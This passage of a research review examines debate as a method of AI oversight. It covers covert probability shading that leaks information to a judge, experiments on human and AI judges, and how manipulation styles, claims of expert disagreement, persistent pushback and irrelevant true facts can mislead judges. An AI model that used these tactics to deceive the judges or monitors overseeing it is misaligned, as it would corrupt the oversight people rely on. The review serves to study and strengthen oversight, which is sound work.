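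As a simplified example, suppose K is 1, every step has a true probability of 50%, and A shades each one by 1/1,200, half of what the rules tolerate. The shading changes A's chance of winning by less than 0.1 percentage points. Each yes-or-no outcome reveals about two millionths of a bit. Someone who counted the outcomes could guess the answer to Q correctly about 70% of the time after 100,000 rounds and about 95% of the time after a million.

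No human judge would notice a bias this small. Holland and colleagues measure the information available to the judge, whether or not the judge recognises or understands it. Their result therefore applies more directly to an AI reading the transcript than to the engineer with a favourite steelmaker. Someone choosing facts to influence a person uses the same freedom, but the calculation doesn't measure how well this works.

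The proposed defence checks a debater's answers for consistency over a sliding window of recent rounds. Honest errors should be too high about as often as too low, so they mostly cancel out over many rounds, whereas deliberate shading adds up. The check therefore reduces how much a debater can shade its answers and still win. The judge has to do more work, but the debaters don't need more samples per round. The check targets only this form of disclosure, so a debater could still convey information in other ways.

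The check works by comparing A's statements with the judgment oracle's answers. It can't find the judge's own systematic errors, because the proofs contain nothing more reliable to compare the judge's answers with.

### Yudkowsky and Irving

At the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his pessimism about AI alignment, argued about scalable oversight for 90 minutes with Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate and now chief scientist at the organisation Resolution. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), they began by taking turns to state a belief while the other held up a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Irving signalled strong disagreement when Yudkowsky said that superalignment, the task of aligning AI far more capable than people, was "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors."

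That disagreement covers much more than judges, but judging is one place where debate relies heavily on institutions. Someone has to find out where people err, choose μ and ε, recruit better experts to check a sample, and start again when debaters discover a new weakness. Yudkowsky's pessimism is easiest to defend for the hardest questions, where there is no known answer to check the judge against and a capable debater may find the judge's mistakes faster than researchers can. In Irving's favor, the judge only has to get small questions right, and an honest debater can look for an argument that survives a fair number of errors.

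There is more reason for optimism when debate is used in training than when the debater is an outsider's privately trained model, because in training the developer can change the judge or the rules before relying on the result. In both cases, much depends on two things a proof cannot establish: how many small questions careful people get wrong in the same way, and how easily an attacker can find those questions.

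## Experiments with equally matched debaters

The proofs treat the judge's answers as true, so researchers use experiments to measure how often real judges are wrong. They pick a question whose answer they already know, then assign the right answer to one debater and a wrong answer to the other. Both debaters are usually copies of the same AI model. The judge is a weaker model or a person without the relevant knowledge, and many studies widen the gap by giving both debaters a text that the judge can't see.

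When the two sides are equally strong, the judge's error rate, which is how often the wrong side wins, estimates E(P, b, b), the error when each side has resources b. If the judge is right 84% of the time, the estimate is 16%. A better liar with the same budget might win more often, so this estimate is not an upper bound. The experiments can show only that similar liars win less often under one protocol than under another.

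### Hidden texts, 2022 to 2024

The early results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a long text to write one argument for the right answer to a question about it and another for a wrong answer. The arguments didn't help judges who hadn't read the full text. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

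In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had more success with skilled human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The judges couldn't read the science fiction story being debated. They saw only the arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. These quotations revealed 3.5% of the story on average. The judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

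This advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, partly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of story. At each turn, a debater drafted 16 arguments and submitted the one that another model rated most persuasive.

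| Debaters and judges | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debaters, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| AI debaters, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | not measured | 80% | 78% |
| AI debaters, human judges (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI debaters, AI judges (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because the extra effort helped the side with the right answer more than it helped the other side. E(P, b, b) therefore fell as b rose. More persuasive consultants, by contrast, made the judge less accurate. The debate result is encouraging for training in which both sides improve together, but it doesn't show what happens when only the liar gets the extra drafts.

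In all these studies, the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, so debate may have helped mainly by giving the judge parts of it. Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2024 with nine sets of questions. For three sets, they hid an article from the judge. For the others, which covered mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, and its only disadvantage, if any, was being a weaker model. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. It clearly beat direct judging only when there was a hidden article, and even then every judge did better by reading the article than by watching a debate about it.

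When nothing was hidden from the judge, the results depended on which model was judging. The weakest judge and the judge that was the same model as the debaters both did worse after a debate than alone. Of the two models in between, one improved slightly and the other showed no clear change.

### 507 people judge unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues ran their experiment in 2026 without a hidden text. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. For each, they wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The judges were 507 people recruited online, who each took part in one session. About half began with a false general belief about the topic, for instance that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed.

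Among people who read a debate, accuracy on the question debated rose from 41.3% beforehand to 57.6% afterwards. Among people who questioned a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The percentages imply that 38 of the 92 people in the debate group were right beforehand and 53 afterwards, while in the consultancy group of 80 the number fell from 41 to 39.

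The rise in the debate group is statistically significant, but that group's accuracy was unusually low at the start. All the other groups began at between 50% and 52%, about what guessing would give, so some of the 16-point gain may be a return to normal. Two of those groups also read a debate on their question before discussing it with others. When these two are pooled with the debate group, accuracy rose from 48% to 59% among about 324 people. About ten points is probably a better estimate of debate's effect here than 16.

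Even so, the wrong side won about four debates in ten. Confident judges were more reliable, but not reliable enough to depend on. Those who put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 made up just over a quarter of the sample, and 75% of them were right. Filtering by confidence worked much better for Khan and colleagues. When they discarded verdicts with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and the remaining verdicts were right 94% of the time. Their judges had verified quotations, while those in the 2026 study had only the debaters' claims.

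Carro and colleagues also tested whether the correction carried over to related statements. Another group read a debate about one statement and then judged a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as people who judged the debated statement. But with 89 people, this result isn't clearly better than guessing.

### AI judges on the same debates

The AI judges started out knowing much more than the people, and debate improved only some of them. These results are for six models that were not told what to believe.

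| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B are statistically significant. Gemma is a small open model, and two other small models also lost accuracy. Gemma was right almost three times in four before the debate but no more often than chance afterwards, although the liar was no stronger than its opponent. Using such a model to judge debates would be worse than asking it directly.

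The experimenters also gave AI judges a general belief to start from, true for half of them and false for the other half. This lowered their accuracy to about 50%, which left more room for debate to improve it. Debate raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and of GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, while three other models barely changed. One of those three was Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among judges with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among judges with a false one. Both groups seem to have taken from the debate whatever supported the belief they already had.

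Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information that the judge lacks, which fits the earlier studies with hidden texts. The AI judges had probably met most of these facts in training, so they had little to learn, and those with false beliefs were wrong because of their instructions. This lack of new information explains why some judges didn't improve, but it doesn't explain a loss of 25 points, because a judge that loses that much must have abandoned many answers that it already had right. The instructed judges' results are also hard to interpret, because the experimenters told them both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough.

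### Votes, discussions and panels

An obvious remedy for unreliable individual judges is to combine the answers of several. Carro and colleagues grouped their human judges' answers and counted votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final accuracy for human judges under any arrangement. These percentages imply 72 groups, so after the debate, weighted voting was right in only two more groups than majority voting.

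Discussion after the debate did not clearly improve accuracy. People who discussed the debate in small groups were right 63.0% of the time beforehand and 62.2% afterward. When each person instead discussed it with two AI models, one arguing for each statement, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be due to chance.

The AI panels show how discussion can do harm. Each panel had three or seven judges with assigned beliefs, and the majority had one more judge than the minority. The experimenters ran every debate twice, once with a majority assigned the true belief and once with a majority assigned the false one. In three-judge panels made up only of Claude Sonnet 4, 25.1% of minority judges changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8.2% of majority judges. When the panel had to agree, 53.8% of minority judges gave in.

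In panels of identical models, minorities that were right gave in more often than minorities that were wrong, so this kind of conformity was harmful on average. When panels mixed models from different companies, the wrong minorities gave in more often.

| Panel | Minority judges who gave up a right answer | Minority judges who gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
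| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The reversal is statistically clear only for panels of seven. In those panels, discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of identical judges fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The judges on mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so the experiment can't show whether the models or the personas made the difference. Adding judges had no reliable effect by itself.

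In identical three-judge panels, judges with a true belief entered the discussion more confident than those with a false one, but gave in more often. An attacker facing a panel like this may need to persuade only a bare majority, because discussion can then win over the remaining judge. A secret vote prevents this, which is a good reason to prefer voting even when the average gain is small.

Voting also has limits when the judges make the same mistakes. The best three-judge jury in *SLMJury*, where small language models compared solutions with a reference answer, was right 89.61% of the time, barely more often than its best member. If the three had made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would have been right about 97% of the time. All ten three-judge juries that could be formed from the five best models scored between 88.8% and 89.6%, because these models tended to fail on the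 same problems. Letting judges criticise one another's verdicts made the results worse, and no panel did as well after discussion as its best member had done alone.

### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people are more likely to have strong views than on mirror life. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. These 68 people judged factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants, and could cite sources.

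Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both sceptical and mainstream judges. Consultancy raised the sceptics' accuracy by five points but lowered the mainstream judges' by more than seven, so the mainstream judges' more accurate general view did not protect them from a bad adviser.

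The clearest sign of danger is that consultants arguing for the wrong answer won over about half of the judges who had started with the right one. In the 140 sessions of this kind, only 49.3% of judges still had the right answer at the end, and among mainstream judges the figure was 39.5%. Consultants arguing for the right answer were more persuasive, and 74.7% of the judges who had begun with the wrong answer changed it.

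Having an opponent prevented many harmful changes of mind without preventing the useful ones, which is what a defence against manipulation should do. Among judges who started out right with low confidence, 11.8% ended up wrong after a debate, compared with 40.7% after a consultancy. Among those who started out right with high confidence, the figures were 13.1% and 26.7%. Judges who started out wrong corrected themselves about as often under either protocol.

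Rahman and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the demographic details and beliefs of their human judges and asked it to judge in their place. With these personas, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time after debates in which the debaters knew whom they were addressing, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. Carro and colleagues gave their AI judges beliefs in a similar way and found no advantage, so the benefit of a persona seems to depend heavily on the model and the wording.

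### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses a format closer to ordinary quality control. A proposer solves a programming problem or a logic puzzle and defends its solution. A critic, which is a copy of the same model, decides whether to agree. The weaker judge sees the whole problem and decides whether the solution is correct. Neither debater has to defend an answer it believes is wrong. The consultancy baseline uses the same proposer without a critic.

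The experimenters tested five pairs of models and scored each judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 percentage points for three pairs and made no clear difference for the other two. For one of those three, a pair of Qwen models, the gain fell from 14 points to 7 when the experimenters simplified the judge's instructions.

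In the only three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge's score after the debate came within about three points of the critic's own. In the other pairs, the critic had little or no advantage, so the judge had nothing to gain by listening to it. The stronger model's greater skill at checking solutions than at producing them couldn't explain the difference, because it was present in every pair.

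The judge also had to check what the critic said. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a programming problem about trees, which are branching diagrams of connected points. The size of a point's subtree is the number of points at or below it. The program had to build a tree with n points whose subtree sizes add up to s, or report that this was impossible. The proposer's code ruled out only values of s below n. The critic objected that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. With three points, one at the top and two below it, the sizes are 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5, yet the code would accept a target of 3. The judge had approved the code without the critic after testing the sample cases, but when the critic took part, it worked through the case of three points and rejected the code.

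In another problem, the proposer's code failed when n was 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge drew up a table of checks that included a special rule for that case, which the code didn't have, and dismissed the objection with high confidence. This judge was gpt-oss-20B, from one of the two pairs that didn't improve. In a sample of its correct verdicts, it had done its own checking 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. The critic's presence seems to have led it to summarise the debate instead of testing the proposer's claim.

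For the pairs that improved, almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Judges gave the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. Once the judge had checked a specific objection, further argument changed little. In these tasks, an objection such as the case of three points is enough to decide the answer. That may not hold when the proposer can dispute the evidence, as it usually can in law or politics. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether rebuttals would be more useful in training.

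Most of the improvement came from catching wrong solutions. With a critic, the judge accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer of them, while the share of right solutions it rejected stayed about the same. Without a critic, two of the three judges were lenient. The third, Claude Opus 4.5, was too reluctant to approve correct solutions, and the largest change in the number of its verdicts came from accepting more of them. The critics also erred towards leniency, letting wrong solutions pass more often than they invented faults in right ones, so a judge who relied on them would still accept some wrong solutions.

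This result is encouraging for training, where rewarding bad work does more damage than withholding some reward from good work. It is limited evidence about manipulation, because the proposer was trying to solve the problem and its wrong solutions were mistakes it had not noticed. Someone who wanted bad code to pass would look for a fault that the critic was likely to miss.

### Whether consultancy is too weak a baseline

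Consultancy is an easy baseline. Kenton and colleagues concede this, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues raise it as an objection. Nobody would choose an adviser whose position was chosen at random, so beating consultancy doesn't show that debate improves on any method people would use.

Comparing average accuracy, though, understates how much debate helps against manipulation. Half of the consultants argue for the right answer, which raises the judge's average accuracy, but an attacker never takes that role. When an adviser is lying, having an opponent present makes a larger difference than the averages suggest. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, judges were ten points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but consultants who argued for the wrong answer won about 63% of the time, compared with 30% for debaters who did so. Michael and colleagues also found a ten-point difference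 in accuracy with human advisers, and the wrong side won 40% of consultancies and 16% of debates.

Letting the consultant choose a side makes the baseline more realistic. On questions about a hidden article, Kenton and colleagues found that judges were more accurate with such a consultant than with a debate in which one side could choose. The consultant usually chose the correct answer, and no opponent argued against it. But judges believed the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong, whereas in debate they rejected many more of the wrong choices. Given the same data, a developer who trusts the model might therefore prefer consultancy, while one who worries about deception should prefer debate.

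Another alternative, double consultancy, lets the judge hear both sides from two advisers who argue for opposite answers without responding to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that debate still did better, although the debaters had practised for the debate format.

The hardest baseline for debate to beat is a judge who hears no arguments. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, to measure how much each protocol favoured the truth over a lie. Debate did better than the unaided judge, and consultancy did worse. A single argument with no questions allowed also did better than consultancy, so questioning the adviser seems to have made this judge easier to mislead. In other experiments where the judge could see everything, debate improved on unaided judging for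 the human judges in 2025 and 2026, but only for some AI judges. This finding is narrower than debate's advantage over consultancy, but more useful.

### What equal matching leaves untested

An experiment with equally matched debaters measures the error rate at only one ratio of resources, so it can rate two protocols as equally good even if one is much worse when the liar has more resources. In a hypothetical case, the wrong side might win 16% of the time under both protocols when the debaters are equal. If the liar had ten times the resources, that rate might rise to 18% under one protocol and 60% under the other.

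The judges' mistakes suggest where an imbalance would matter. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. Khan and colleagues found that the most common cause of wrong verdicts was a weak case for the right answer, usually because the debater had picked poor quotations. Both groups took this as a reason to expect better results from stronger debaters. These findings also suggest that an attacker who is not an especially good liar could still gain a lot from facing a weak opponent.

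The liars in these experiments may also have been less capable than the honest debaters. Companies train their models to be honest, which could make them worse at arguing for falsehoods, and weak liars make debate look safer than it is. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results would hold for models that are inclined to deceive. Their debaters could also support their claims with quotations that the judge knew were genuine. Without these, they note, the liar could have invented a story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not have detected it. Neither debater had private evidence, because both read the same text.

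The experimenters also chose the questions. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters argued over fixed statements, so their results describe average performance rather than performance on the worst claims an attacker could steer the debate towards. In most of these studies, the debaters also couldn't practise on the judge over many debates and keep what worked. Michael and colleagues warn that there may be strong dishonest strategies that their debaters never found or gave up on too early. Reading the transcripts wouldn't reveal these strategies, since someone would have to think of each one and then guess whether the judge would fall for it. Michael and colleagues expect that finding out whether such strategies exist would require AI debaters good enough to search for them under much heavier pressure to win.

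## Experiments that add manipulation to one side of the argument

In most experiments with equally matched debaters, one debater must defend a wrong answer but gets no special instructions to manipulate the judge. To test how much presentation matters, researchers keep the evidence nearly constant and change how one side argues. Liu and colleagues at Brown University did this with human judges and detective stories.

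### Manipulating either side of a detective debate

Liu and colleagues took four stories, including the one about the stolen necklace, and generated an ordinary debate for each. They then had a language model rewrite one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four styles:

- Anchoring, in which the debater picks one fact from the opening and measures everything else against it.
- Fallacies, such as attacking an exaggerated version of the opponent's claim.
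- Jargon, in which a witness's small mistake about the time becomes a "localized temporal inconsistency".
- Verbosity, in which the debater adds a second reason, with supporting facts, so that the case seems more complete.

The experimenters applied each style to each side of each story in two versions, which made 64 manipulated debates. The 369 participants judged these and four ordinary debates.

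The manipulation helped the accuser of the real culprit in half of the manipulated debates and the accuser of an innocent suspect in the other half. Without this balance, a wrong verdict is hard to interpret. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025), one small AI model gave a true answer while another vigorously defended a falsehood. The AI judge often chose the falsehood, sometimes with high confidence. But only the false side used the vigorous style, so the judge may have been responding to the style or already believed the falsehood. When both sides take turns using the style, a judge who responds to the evidence will keep choosing the culprit even when the style switches sides, and one who responds to the style will change its verdict.

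The manipulation helped the truth about as often as it hurt it, which also makes accuracy the wrong measure here. The study's counts imply that judges were right in 51.4% of ordinary debates and 51.5% of manipulated ones, so judging by accuracy alone would make the manipulation appear to have had no effect.

### A shift of 8.6 points

| Who used the manipulative style | Judges | Judges who sided with the first speaker |
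|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |

Moving the manipulation from the second speaker to the first raised the first speaker's share by 17.2 points. Because this change removes help from one side and gives it to the other, a single manipulation has half that effect, or 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The judge wrongly sided with the accuser of an innocent suspect in about 49% of ordinary debates and about 57% of those in which that accuser used the manipulation.

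The figure of 8.6 is the average of two different results. Compared with ordinary debates, a manipulative first speaker lost about 4 points and a manipulative second speaker gained 21. Manipulation may work best for whoever speaks last. It is also possible that the 72 judges of ordinary debates favoured the first speaker unusually strongly. The statistical model behind the 8.6 puts the first speaker's normal share at 61%, which is just within the margin of error.

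None of the four styles had a statistically significant effect on its own. The estimates were 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies, each from fewer than 80 judges. The differences between them could easily be due to chance, so the study can't show which style is most dangerous. Verbosity is also the least clear case of manipulation, because the extra reason was relevant and drew on real facts from the story, so a judge who gave it some weight was not necessarily making a mistake.

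Liu and colleagues report an even larger effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. But each story used only one order. The culprit's accuser spoke first in the two stories that people found easiest and second in the two they found hardest, so the stories' difficulty may explain most of the gap.

Two features of the design affect how far the 8.6 points apply to real debates. First, the opponent never responded to the manipulation, because Liu and colleagues left the other side's speeches unchanged to keep everything else constant. The opponent therefore could not say that the jargon added nothing or that the accuser had misquoted them. The experiment shows how judges react when an opponent argues competently but ignores the manipulation, and a good opponent who responded to it might reduce the effect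 considerably.

The second is that the study included only manipulated debates that had already moved at least one of six AI models. Typical manipulations would therefore probably have had a smaller effect. In the two stories where the culprit's accuser spoke first, the published AI verdicts imply an average shift of about 23 points. This is partly a result of the selection, but it suggests that manipulations chosen to work on AI judges are much less effective on people, though still harmful.

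### What the judges noticed

After giving their verdicts, 55% of judges who had read a manipulated debate reported noticing bias, compared with 49% of those who had read an ordinary one. While 30% could name the manipulated side, only 11% could name the technique. Verbosity was the easiest technique to recognise, but only about one in five judges who saw it identified both the technique and the side using it.

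Experience did not help. People who said they knew the technique well followed it as often as those who didn't, and people very familiar with detective stories named the culprit less often than those with little familiarity (42% against 58%). Judges who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Confident judges were also slightly more likely to side with the manipulator, so discarding uncertain verdicts would not have removed the manipulated ones.

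Many judges also explained their verdicts in writing before anyone had asked them about bias. Among 194 coded explanations of manipulated debates, only 13 mentioned a bias. Eight of those 13 judges (62%) sided with the manipulator, compared with 64% of judges whose explanations mentioned neither a bias nor a flaw in reasoning. Some had noticed the wrong bias, including one judge who admitted to favouring a suspect with a similarly reserved personality and got the answer wrong.

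Nine of the 19 judges who pointed out a flaw in someone's reasoning (47%) sided with the manipulator. Judges who based their verdict on a contradiction in a story or testimony were the most resistant, with two of eight siding with the manipulator. Half of these eight could also name the manipulated side, compared with 29% of the others. This fits the idea that checking whether a case is consistent protects judges better than watching for tricks. But eight people is a very small group, and all of them had judged the easiest of the four stories.

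Relying on physical evidence had a different effect. In the necklace story, Fiona Duncan's high heels had left marks in the carpet. Judges who relied on physical evidence in that story were right 85% of the time, while those who relied on something else, often the colonel's opportunity to take the necklace, were right 25% of the time. Across all four stories, judges who relied on physical evidence sided with the manipulator 69% of the time. Physical evidence helped judges find the culprit, but there is no sign that it made them less responsive to style.

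### AI judges and empty appeals

AI judges have the same weakness, even on questions with a definite answer. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), all 14 AI judges tested gave inflated scores to wrong solutions to math problems when the solutions contained persuasive language. The effect persisted when the judge compared two solutions instead of scoring one.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) compares several kinds of appeal with a neutral note, using more than 100,000 prompts. Relative to the note, citing an authority multiplied the odds of a changed verdict by 3.1, reporting a majority opinion by 4.7, and changing the emotional tone by 18.3. If a neutral note changed 2% of verdicts, for example, these appeals would change about 6%, 9% and 27%. Judge models also differ widely in how well they withstand technical attacks. In *Style Over Substance* (2026), the same alterations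 reversed 19.9% of one judge's verdicts and no more than 3.5% of some others'.

### Pushback after the verdict

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, tested what happens when a person who disagrees with an AI judge keeps talking to it. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each compared 100 pairs of chatbot responses. When the researchers repeated the question, two of the 200 verdicts changed, and when they neutrally asked the judge to reconsider, none did. When they argued for the response the judge had rejected, 49% changed.

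A bare claim that outside experts disagreed influenced these judges more than an argument did. It was the most effective challenge, reversing 74% of verdicts. In another run, the judges faced three challenges in a row. After the first, an expression of doubt, 10% of verdicts differed from the original. That share rose to 39% after the claim about experts, then fell to 19% after the third challenge, which gave reasons for a particular response.

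The judges rated their confidence at 70 or more out of 100 in every case, including for verdicts they were about to reverse, so the ratings gave no warning of a reversal. When they reversed a verdict, their new justification usually had little in common with the original. They seem to have changed the verdict and then found reasons for it, rather than finding an error in their original justification.

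The 49% figure calls for some caution. In a second test, Dutta and Moharir chose which response to argue for without regard to the judge's verdict, so about half of the challenges supported the verdict. Only 19.4% of verdicts changed, and the judges moved away from the response being argued for about as often as towards it. The published rates imply that the judges dropped roughly 18% of the verdicts that the challenge opposed and 21% of those it supported. Why opposing challenges succeeded so much more often in the first test is unclear. The second test suggests that pushback can make these judges change their verdicts without steering them to a chosen answer. Both models were also fairly old by 2026.

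*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, covers nine newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models judged whether material was safe, toxic or written by AI, and how directly a chatbot had answered political questions. A challenger then objected to their judgments for ten turns. In some conversations it followed a fixed script, which might express doubt, give a counterargument, cite an expert or claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. In others, a separate AI model read the conversation and wrote each new objection.

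The study's summary gives reversal rates of 25% to 71% for fixed scripts and 62% to 91% for the AI persuader. In the detailed results, these ranges match each task's average across the nine judges. The range for fixed scripts matches only the yes-or-no tasks under the most effective script, which was the one about three reviewers. The milder scripts often had much less effect. On one safety task with a five-point scale, repeating a counterargument changed only 2% of ratings.

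The AI persuader's advantage over the best script, the claim about three reviewers, is also smaller than those ranges suggest. By the tenth turn, the AI persuader had changed 54.5% of yes-or-no verdicts and the script 43.5%. On five-point scales, the figures were 44.5% and 39.6%. The higher range of 62% to 91% probably counts any verdict that changed under at least one of three persuaders, or at any point in the conversation. That is a reasonable measure of the danger from an attacker who can try several approaches, but not of one persuader's success rate.

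After one objection, the persuader did no better than the claim about three reviewers. The claim stopped changing more verdicts after about four turns, while the persuader kept changing them until the conversation ended. An evaluation that allows only one challenge would therefore miss most of the benefit of adapting to the judge.

Reversals usually made the verdict worse. In *Jagged Judges*, 56% to 63% of the reversals produced by fixed scripts moved away from the correct answer, as did 70% of those produced by the AI persuader. This may reflect how often the judges were right to begin with, rather than pressure working better against the truth. If a judge is right 70% of the time and reverses verdicts at random, 70% of the reversals will be harmful. Dutta and Moharir's judges changed 54% of the verdicts that conflicted with human preferences and only 45% of those that agreed with them.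 Even so, 64% of the reversals were harmful, because about two thirds of the original verdicts had agreed with human preferences.

The items in *Jagged Judges* were deliberately difficult. On a more typical sample from one safety task, the share of verdicts changed by fixed scripts was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, while the share changed by the AI persuader was about the same.

These conversations were more like consultancy than debate, because the challenger spoke alone and nobody defended the original verdict. A debate protocol can also prevent such challenges by forbidding anyone to address the judge after the verdict. A debater could still claim the support of experts during the debate, but the opponent would at least have a chance to dispute the claim.

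A low reversal rate is a good sign only if the judge still corrects its mistakes. A judge who ignored all objections would also have a low rate, but would be useless. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which studies AI models as legal decision-makers, describes the aim as a judge who is persuadable, "but not unduly so".

### A few fact-checks can make a judge worse

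Letting the judge check some of the facts seems an obvious defence. One experiment tested this with 106 questions about three invented continents, so that no judge could know the answers beforehand. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, read a one-page description of a continent and argued for opposite answers. The judge saw only the debate, but could ask a fact-checking model whether the description supported a particular statement. The possible replies were "yes", "no" and "not addressed".

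| Fact-checks allowed | Liar wins before the larger judge | Liar wins before the smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

For both judges, the liar's success rate was 7.5 percentage points higher with two fact-checks than with none. The larger judge, another copy of the debaters' model, gave about 30 wrong verdicts in 318 debates with two fact-checks, compared with six with none. The increase is less certain for the smaller judge, Llama 3 8B. With 20 fact-checks, the larger judge made no mistakes in 39 debates, but a sample that small is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%.

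The experimenter read the debates that judges decided correctly without fact-checks but incorrectly with them, and found two patterns. In the first, the judge checked a statement by the honest debater that was true or nearly true, and the fact-checker rejected it. For example, one judge asked whether the text said that a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it, so the answer should have been "not addressed". The fact-checker answered "no", and the honest side lost credibility over a detail. This pattern accounted for about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes.

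In the other pattern, the judge checked a claim by the liar that was true but irrelevant. The fact-checker confirmed it, and the judge then trusted the liar's whole argument more. This pattern accounted for about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes. Better fact-checking wouldn't prevent these mistakes, because the fact-checker was right.

Nobody instructed the liars in this experiment to exploit the fact-checks. An attacker who knew that the judge could check only two statements could fill a speech with accurate, impressive and irrelevant facts, and the judge would probably check one of them. The proofs avoid this problem because their rules determine which statement the judge checks, and that statement decides the debate. In this experiment, the judge chose what to check and then had to work out how much it mattered.

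### Scoring the arguments separately

Another remedy is to replace the judge's overall impression with smaller judgments. Liu and colleagues suggest having judges rate the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before they decide, much as judges in court do with checklists, but they didn't test this. A related experiment shows that making AI judges write down the evidence doesn't guarantee that they will use it. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), AI judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. When the evidence conflicted and a judge still chose one side, it had usually listed evidence for the other side itself. This was less common for two open models, at 47% and 35% of such verdicts.

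Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, take the final decision away from the judge. An AI model looks at every pair of arguments in a debate and scores how strongly one attacks the other. A fixed formula then calculates each argument's strength. An argument loses strength when others attack it and regains some when another argument attacks its attackers. With the study's usual settings,

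strength = (1 + 0.6 × total strength of defenders) / (1 + total strength of attackers),

where the score for each attack or defence determines how much it counts. The program repeats the calculation until the strengths stop changing.

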